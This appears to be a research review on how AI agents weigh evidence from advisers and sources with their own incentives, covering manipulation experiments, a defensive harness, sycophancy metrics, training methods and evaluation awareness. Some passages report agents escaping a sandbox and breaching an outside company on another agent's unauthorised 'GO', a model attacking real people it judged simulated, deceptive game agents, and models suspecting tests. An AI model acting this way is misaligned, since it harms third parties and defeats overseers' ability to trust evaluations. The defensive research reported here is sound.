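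For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model was never above 0.19 and was sometimes slightly negative. When they added one sentence to ask the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, all 12 correlations rose, eight of them significantly. The highest reached 0.31, up from about zero. Even with that sentence, the models did worse on long transcripts than on short ones.

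The drop from 0.9 to below 0.2 probably overstates the models' loss of vigilance. In the vignettes, each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, where only the speaker and the incentive changed, so the intended comparison was hard to miss. The advertisements also contain product details that the rational model ignores, so the ratings of a sensible reader who used those details would also correlate poorly with the rational model's. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the models were responding to signs of competence. The gain from the extra sentence is better evidence that some vigilance was missing, because the advertisements were the same with and without it. The sentence worked much like the one-line hint in Enke's experiment.

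All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and in the experiments they only had to give ratings. Later work has tested newer models in tasks where they have to act.

### Agents that follow bad advice

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack an outside company. Then another agent, which had no power to give permission, wrote "GO" on a message board they shared. The first agent treated this report of permission as actual authorisation and ran the code.

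Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite this incident as the reason for their experiments. They gave agents three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download among real websites that also led to scams and viruses;
- choosing the best of four listings from online marketplaces, one of which was a scam;
- choosing which of four proposed code changes would fix a security flaw.

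At each step, GPT-5 acted as an outside adviser and sent the agent a suggestion of one or two sentences. GPT-5 had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead the agent. The percentages are the share of tasks solved, averaged over the three kinds of task.

| Agent | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
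| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the agents' performance by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. With a malicious adviser they chose the best marketplace listing 22 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had picked one of the four at random.

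Some of the misleading messages relied on selective evidence. One recommended a 1969 Camaro convertible, listing its good points and presenting its price, about half that of its rivals, as a saving. The helpful adviser saw the same listings and gave the low price as a reason for caution.

The averages come from only 24 tasks, four of them on the web. The largest fall in the study, Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 75 per cent to zero on the web tasks, is therefore a difference of three tasks. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since every model did worse with a malicious adviser on every kind of task. In a further test with ten puzzles from the game Sokoban, malicious advice lowered scores by 20 points on average, but two of the six models did no worse.

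Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (the best possible). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted it naively. This explains much of the failure, though perhaps not all of it. With an average of −0.47, the agents could still have misjudged many individual pieces of malicious advice, and the question may have prompted them to make an evaluation they would not otherwise have made.

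*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar gap in six models across more than a million trials. The models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. They endorsed a source even after flagging the fabrication in their reasoning.

### Keeping the advice away from the decision

Robinson and colleagues built a harness, a program around the model, to make the model use these evaluations. The harness queries the model in three separate conversations. In the first, the model extracts the action that the adviser recommends. In the second, it gives that action a rating v, between −1 and 1, without seeing the adviser's words. In the third, it chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

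The harness also keeps an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 1/2. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of such a rating if the adviser is benevolent and (1 − v)/2 as the probability if he is malicious, and applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior. It then moves part of the way there:

new λ = old λ + 0.5 × |v| × (posterior − old λ)

Finally, it compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If the two actions differ, it takes the adviser's when λ is larger and the agent's own when τ is larger.

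The harness protected the agents largely by making them ignore advice. With it, they solved 67 per cent of tasks under malicious advice, recovering most of what they had lost. Under helpful advice they solved 74 per cent, 17 points fewer than without the harness and only about 3 more than with no adviser.

The formula shows why. In the shopping and coding tasks the agent makes a single decision, so λ changes only once. Starting from 1/2, a positive rating raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v², which cannot exceed 0.75. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time alone will therefore reject any advice that it rates below 0.89. If τ were 0.5 instead, the harness would accept any advice with a positive rating. Robinson and colleagues also tried that setting. Averaged over the shopping and coding tasks, the results were:

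| Arrangement | Solved with a malicious adviser | Solved with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 31% | 95% |
| Harness, τ = the agent's own success rate | 65% | 78% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |
| No adviser | 67% | 67% |

On these tasks, the lower threshold did better than having no harness, whichever adviser the agent had. It also did better than having no adviser unless more than about 74 per cent of advisers were malicious. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the simple rule "follow advice if you would rate the action well without hearing the argument for it". Because the harness depends on the models' ratings, this rule failed on the web tasks, where the models gave even good steps an average rating of only 0.05. Agents with a helpful adviser reached the download just a third of the time on those tasks.

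Robinson and colleagues also tried a plain warning, which told the agent that the suggestion might be helpful or manipulative and to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. The warning recovered 18 points when the advice was malicious but lost 16 when it was helpful. It made almost no difference when the malicious advice was about code, perhaps because an agent already convinced by the adviser's argument will believe the advice is correct.

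### Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

In *Under the Influence*, the agent knew nothing about the adviser's record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models the sources' records and measured how much the models used them. In a typical problem, two sources contradict each other about a fact. One was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again.

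The source with four right out of eight did no better than chance, so its report carries no weight. The other source's track record, taken at face value, gives a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of whatever it reports. If nothing else separates the two accounts, a model should always choose the better source's account, and its choice should change whenever the track records are swapped. The table shows how far the swap shifted the models' choices on the 300 most tightly controlled problems. The last column shows how much it mattered whether reports came from separate original records or from the same one.

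| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify which source had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not depend on it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) mentions another benchmark, Learn2Discern, that also distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but making too little use of that judgment.

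GPT-6 Sol handles independence better than its figure suggests. In a simpler comparison, its choices shifted by 42 points depending on whether two messengers passed on the same original record or two separate ones. Qwen3.5-27B handled this kind of problem sensibly. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2 points, having a second messenger relay the same record moved them by 6, and adding a separate record moved them by 59. A sender would therefore gain little by getting ten people to repeat one favourable fact to such a model.

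Zhang, Jiang and Lu then tried to make three Qwen models use information they already had. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 for Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a ledger added little. Adding a general rule for how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points for both. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B's answers never depended on the sources' records, although the rule made them depend more on whether reports were independent. The problems were invented, and nobody has yet tried these prompt changes on other families of models.

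### The order of the evidence

Some of the same models responded strongly to the order in which the text presented events, which should not matter. Changing only this order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points. A sender who has to disclose everything may still control the order.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tests this with trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. The researchers split each trial into pieces of evidence and presented them to a model over three rounds, asking for a verdict after each round. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other. By the end of the third round, the model had seen the same evidence in both conditions.

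After the first round, GPT-5 convicted 87 per cent of defendants when the prosecution's best evidence came first and 22 per cent when it came last. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 87 and 45 per cent. The researchers had told both models to update by Bayes' rule. The models had seen different evidence at this stage, so a gap is not in itself an error. But a receiver who knew that a prosecutor had arranged the evidence would expect weaker evidence to follow a strong start, and would be more cautious about convicting. The listener in the coin example discounted the salesman's three heads in a similar way.

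Later rounds are the clearer test, because the order of the evidence should stop mattering once all of it is in. The researchers found that it still mattered for both large and small models. They compare this to people's tendency to discount later evidence that conflicts with what they have already concluded. A prosecutor facing such a judge could gain from choosing the order of the documents, even while handing over all of them.

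### What suspicion costs

A model that ignored everyone would pass any test that contained only malicious advice, so Robinson and colleagues needed helpful advisers as well. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of what happens when agents doubt an honest speaker. In its game, four agents, each a different model, choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to an agent that has the room to itself and less to one that shares. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does. The agents have 35 seconds to talk before they start choosing.

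The informed agent warned the others or steered them away from the death room in 79 of 392 games. Of the uninformed agents who voiced scepticism about its warnings, 44 per cent then entered the death room, compared with 21 per cent of the other uninformed agents. The sceptics did worse than they would have if the four agents had taken a room each and the informed one had avoided the death room, in which case one in three uninformed agents would have entered it. Some sceptics may have thought the warning was a trick to keep a good room free.

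The gap is an association, and sceptics may have differed in other ways. They may have lost time arguing while others claimed the safe rooms, or mostly doubted vague warnings. Casey and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that agents objected because an earlier plan had assigned them the death room. Only 15 of 237 agents were in that position when the first warning came, and they were less sceptical than the rest.

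Suspicion was reasonable in this game. Across all 392 runs, the informed agents behaved deceptively 73 per cent of the time. But they mostly did so by proposing the death room to somebody else or by keeping quiet, and Casey and colleagues classed only one run as deception by false statement. An agent therefore had good reason to distrust an invitation into a room but much less reason to distrust a warning about one. Believing a false warning would also have done little harm, since three other rooms remained. A receiver who discounts everything from an unreliable group equally will miss such differences, because the likelihood ratio depends on the report as well as the speaker.

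The agents may have doubted the informed agent's knowledge more than its motives. Nothing in their instructions suggested that any player could know where the death room was. In another version of the game, the researchers told every agent that one of them knew the location, without saying which. Deception became much rarer in six of the eight models, although some informed agents, mostly Grok 4.6, lied when the others asked whether they were the one who knew. Honest warnings became far more effective. When the informed agent was honest, at least one agent entered the death room in 88 per cent of runs of the original game, compared with one run out of 229 in the new version.

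## Training and testing models to reason about the source of evidence

A test of whether a model reasons about its source, rather than trusting or doubting it by habit, must present identical evidence under different selection rules, so that only the rule can explain a change in the answer. It must include items where trust is right and items where it is wrong. Each item also needs an exact correct probability, because a model can adjust in the right direction but by far too much.

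### One sentence from five speakers

The ten-flip coin example can supply all of this. In each item, the speaker again truthfully tells the receiver that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads, and the receiver has to give the probability that the coin favours heads. The items differ only in what she knows about the speaker.

The table compares the correct answers with those of three receivers who each follow a habit. The literal reader treats the three heads as a random sample. The blanket sceptic ignores every speaker. The third receiver ignores speakers who have something to gain and takes the others literally.

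| Speaker | Correct answer | Literal reader | Blanket sceptic | Trusts only the disinterested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the positions in advance and gains nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Fixed the positions in advance and earns a bonus if she says heads | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Teacher who picks three flips that point to the right coin, if he can | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
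| Salesman who names three heads if he can | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clerk whose form has space only for heads, and who lists them all | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.172 |

The teacher deserves more trust than a random sample would. He knows which coin it is, and if it favoured tails, he would have fewer than three tails to show only 0.3 per cent of the time, so his three heads have a likelihood ratio of nearly 300. The clerk has no motive, but his report is the most misleading of the five if she takes it literally.

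All three habits score about equally badly on this set. The literal reader would be almost perfect on the first three items alone, and on the last two alone the sceptic's error would be about a quarter of the literal reader's. The choice of items can therefore make either habit look like good judgment. Someone who gives the same answer every time can do no better than 0.116, by always answering 0.68. A model that scores below that must be using information about the speaker.

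Another check, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, is whether a receiver's answers average to her starting probability, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Suppose the salesman names three heads 85 per cent of the time and otherwise stays silent. If the literal reader starts at 0.50 and answers 0.89 to the heads and 0.50 to the silence, her answers average 0.83, so she fails. The sceptic passes because her answers always average 0.50. The check can catch a mistake, but passing it does not show that a receiver understands the rule.

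A program can calculate the correct answers by going through all 1,024 sequences of ten flips and adding up how often each speaker would say the sentence. A real test would also need items that swap heads and tails, unfamiliar numbers, and rules that were not in the model's training data, because many models have been trained on text about the Monty Hall puzzle. It should state the rule in some items and require the model to infer it in others. A model that succeeds only when the rule is stated can do the arithmetic but does not infer the rule.

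### Discrimination and readiness to concede

Many tests record only how often a model gives way to someone who disagrees with it. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, splits that behaviour into two parts. Let H be how often the model gives way when the speaker is right, and F how often it does so when he is wrong. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

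where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong speakers, and a higher c means more reluctance to give way to anyone. For example, one model might give way to 98 per cent of right speakers and 64 per cent of wrong ones, another to 80 and 20 per cent, and another to 20 and 0.6 per cent. All of them have a d′ of about 1.7, but c is −1.2 for the first, 0 for the second and 1.7 for the third. A model that always gives way and a model that never does have no discrimination at all, like the literal reader and the sceptic.

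In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in seven models. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, and separated those it got right from those it got wrong. A simulated user then pressed the model to change its answer, using the same wording whether the user was right or wrong. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat himself or name a textbook.

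Both versions of GPT-6 Luna had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to a wrong user at most 25 per cent of the time. The three Ministral models did so 53 to 81 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 55 to 97 per cent of the time, and all of them had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96 per cent of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so it would have scored near the top on a test that counted only accepted corrections.

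When the user named a textbook without saying what it contained, five of the seven models became more likely to give way and four of them became worse at discriminating. Stronger wording mostly had little further effect, but it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived re-examination. When the user claimed authority, Llama then gave in to wrong users 11 per cent of the time, down from 97, but it also accepted correction from right users only 38 per cent of the time, down from 99. Only Llama got better at telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that gain may reflect how close its original rates were to 100 per cent. GPT-6 Luna became less likely to change its answers without getting better at this distinction.

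The models were much firmer about actions. In a second experiment, they handled customer support under a policy that allowed them to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each. The policy specified exactly which message counted, so the models did not have to judge how persuasive the user was.

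This d′ measures more than a model's judgment of its source. A model that can rework a problem may notice who is right without considering the user, and the questions it got right may differ in difficulty from those it got wrong. The user could also assert falsehoods, so this was not a test of filtered evidence. In the coin items, the facts are true and only the speaker changes, which avoids both problems.

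### Testing models against exact posteriors

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test with exact answers for reports that share a source. A hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources make three reports each. Every report is right 65 per cent of the time, but the researchers varied the correlation between one source's errors. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, and as one if the reports are copies. They count as 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6. A single report has a likelihood ratio of 1.86, so three agreeing reports can have a ratio anywhere from 1.86 to 6.4.

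The prompt gave the models all these parameters. Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy for double counting, an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. A positive number in the last column means this instruction moved the model's answers further from the exact posterior.

| Model | Weight of three agreeing reports, correlation 0.3 | The same, correlation 0.6 | Change in average squared error from the instruction, independent errors |
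|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.70 | 1.27 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.70 | 1.27 | +0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.28 | +0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.014 |

Opus and Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly without help. When the errors were independent, they followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse because they threw away good evidence. Luna's answers matched the instruction in only 165 of the 744 problems but got better. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the errors were independent and better by about as much when the reports were copies. A fixed discount can therefore worsen the answers of a receiver that was already reasoning correctly.

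Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may account for much of the gap. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured what reasoning improves. They used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. After pressing buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, the player has to say which one is different. An ideal player succeeds in 68 per cent of games. People succeeded in about 61 per cent, much like the best models.

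Guiomar and colleagues calculated how an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence each player had collected. This let them measure separately how much players lost by choosing the wrong buttons and by misreading the results. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from misreading by 10.9 percentage points on average, and those from choosing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Every model was worse than people at choosing evidence. An agent that receives six glowing reviews also needs to choose evidence well, because it has to decide which customers to call and what to ask the supplier.

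The prompts in the double-counting test also said which reports came from the same source. A model reading the web has to work this out, and the way the text is divided into records can mislead it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting passages from one document into four records raised the models' support for the document's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the models' support for the passages' answer by 9 to 32 points.

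A sender who spreads one brochure over four pages can gain influence without adding any facts. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that if the same words could have come from one source or from four, no program that uses only the text can always tell which. The receiver therefore needs some outside record of where the pages came from.

### Training a receiver

One way to train a model is to have it imitate a program that reasons correctly. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way to recommend flights. A Bayesian program inferred a user's preferences from her earlier choices, and the models learned to copy its predictions, including its uncertain early guesses. This worked better than training them on the user's actual favourites, and the improvement carried over to other recommendation tasks.

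A model can learn more from a training example labelled with the exact probability than from one labelled with the true answer. When the salesman names three heads, the coin is biased towards heads in 59 per cent of cases. If each example is labelled only with which coin it was, a model needs about 390 such examples to estimate that frequency to within 5 percentage points, whereas a single example labelled with the exact posterior gives it directly.

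But nothing in the flight task suggested that the user chose flights to mislead the program. A model that learned to copy the program could become very good at interpreting evidence literally. It can learn to reason about selection this way only if the program it copies includes the selection rule in its calculation.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this by training models on a known reporting process. In their problems, the text identifies each report as either a new observation or a repeat of an old one. They wrote several versions of each problem and trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 of these sets of versions. Some versions came with the exact posterior. For others, the training penalised a model if its answer changed when a report only repeated known evidence, or changed by the wrong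 amount when the evidence was new.

The comparison models were copies of these models trained only on the exact posteriors. After eight repeated reports, their odds had moved by a factor of about 2.8 for Qwen and 3.0 for Phi, when they should not have moved at all. With the extra penalties, the factor was about 1.1 for both. The error in responding to new evidence also fell by 41 to 44 per cent, so the models had not just learned to ignore reports. In a simulated conversation where people repeated a model's confident answers back to it, the extra training made its beliefs drift less.

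The comparison was not quite even because the fully trained models saw thirteen versions of each problem, while the others saw only seven, none with repeated reports. Some of the gain may come simply from having seen repeated reports. The extra training also made the models' basic probability estimates somewhat worse on problems with unfamiliar priors and accuracy records.

The same method could cover withheld evidence. Two training examples would contain the same sentence about the 4th, 6th and 9th flips, one from the speaker who fixed his positions and the other from the clerk who lists every head. Training would reward a model for giving odds 128 times lower when the sentence comes from the clerk. This might add little for the strongest models, which can already do such sums when given the rule. They would learn more from examples that describe the speaker's situation and leave them to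 work out the rule.

An older method uses training data to teach a model which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, attached one random string of characters to statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and another to statements that did not. When later trained on new statements, the models learned more from those with the first string, without being told what it meant. This affects what a model learns during training, not how it treats a document that a user shows it.

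Learned trust of this kind would not protect a model from a salesman who says only true things but leaves out relevant facts, because he would still get the reliable marker. The model would have to learn separately to account for what he leaves out, from examples that include the omitted facts.

According to Liu, Zhou and Wang, a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues, *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a claim could make open models prefer a less credible source to a more credible one. Schuster and colleagues trained models to copy a teacher's answers and added a prompt about credibility. With both changes, repetition had little effect on which source the models preferred.

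*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) addresses the risk that training makes a model too suspicious. The researchers created conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another towards a right or wrong answer, then trained models to prefer the responses that led to right answers. These models gave in less to misinformation and changed their answers less often when challenged, but remained open to good corrections. Models trained only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, lacked this balance. Basta and colleagues object that studies of this kind report the rates of accepting good and bad persuasion separately. Both rates fall when a model gives way less often, so only a measure like d′ can show whether it has become better at telling good persuasion from bad.

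In all these methods, the senders stay the same while the receiver learns. If we instead trained the judge and the prosecutor in turns, the judge would learn to convict while most of the accused were guilty, the prosecutor would then learn to accuse everyone, and the judge would then learn to acquit everyone. No fixed response to the word "guilty" is right at every stage, so further training could keep repeating this cycle.

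The judge could learn a more lasting policy if each training example also showed her how the prosecutor designed his investigation, or gave her his track record. She could then learn to convict only if he accuses no more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, which remains the right policy when he changes his behaviour. The training would also need to include honest prosecutors, or she would learn to ignore every accusation.

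### When selection helps the receiver

Teachers select evidence too, usually to help. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for testing whether models recognise this. Its mathematical model closely resembles the one by Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, but replaces the adviser with a teacher and the listener's reward with the student's learning. The framework is a useful addition to tests of vigilance, because a receiver who learns only to discount selected evidence would underrate the teacher in the coin test.

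Chen and colleagues' evidence for it is weak. Their experiments adapt those of Wu and colleagues to translation lessons and use models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The first experiment has 30 trials per condition. They propose a prompt that tells a model to consider the type of instruction and the speaker's pay-offs, so any improvement from the prompt could have the same cause as the gain Wu and colleagues got from one sentence about incentives. Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.958 with human judgments, but a high correlation does not show that a model changes its beliefs by the right amount.

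Their first result also fits poorly with the theory. Evidence chosen by a well-informed teacher who wants the student to learn should often move the student more than evidence seen by accident. The models moved less after deliberate feedback than after accidentally seeing a teacher's own translation, yet Chen and colleagues count this as successful discrimination. The paper also contains broken citation commands, and it cites work on the mathematics of computer networks to support claims about teaching. The idea needs a better experiment, perhaps one with exact answers like the teacher's 0.997.

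### Models that suspect a test

A model that reasons about whether it is being tested is already reasoning about why it received these inputs. Suspecting a test can be rational. Suppose one conversation in 100 is a test, and an adviser's commission appears right beside his recommendation in half of the tests but in only one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. A model that sees this arrangement should assign an 83 per cent probability to being in a test.

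The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

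A good test result is harder to apply to real use if the model suspected it was being tested. For example, a model might discount a sales pitch correctly 90 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 50 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but only 5 per cent of real conversations, it would be right in 88 per cent of the test runs and 52 per cent of the conversations. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, so the real gap could be much smaller, but we can't determine its size from the test score alone.

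Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested seems to matter. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, meaning that the model's internal states connected this awareness to a particular choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

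Suspicion about where evidence comes from can also make a model behave worse. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The model was badly wrong about where its inputs came from, or at least gave a bad argument for treating them as harmless.

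Evaluators can also receive filtered evidence. Suppose a model considers a speaker's motives only when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 per cent of test runs. It will pass 96 per cent of the time, while a model that always considers motives will pass every time. A single pass therefore favours the better model by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.96, or about 1.04. The evaluators' record is accurate, but it mostly shows how the first model behaves when it suspects a test.

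A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for the coin items. Any model can recognise them as a test, but they measure whether it can work out the right answer, and suspecting a test doesn't help it do the arithmetic. To learn whether a model will think about how evidence was selected in ordinary use, an evaluator has to place the items inside realistic work and compare matched pairs that look equally like tests. If suspicion makes the model equally cautious about both speakers in a pair, much of its effect cancels out, but if it makes the model search harder for hidden motives, the comparison will still overstate how well the model does when it suspects nothing.
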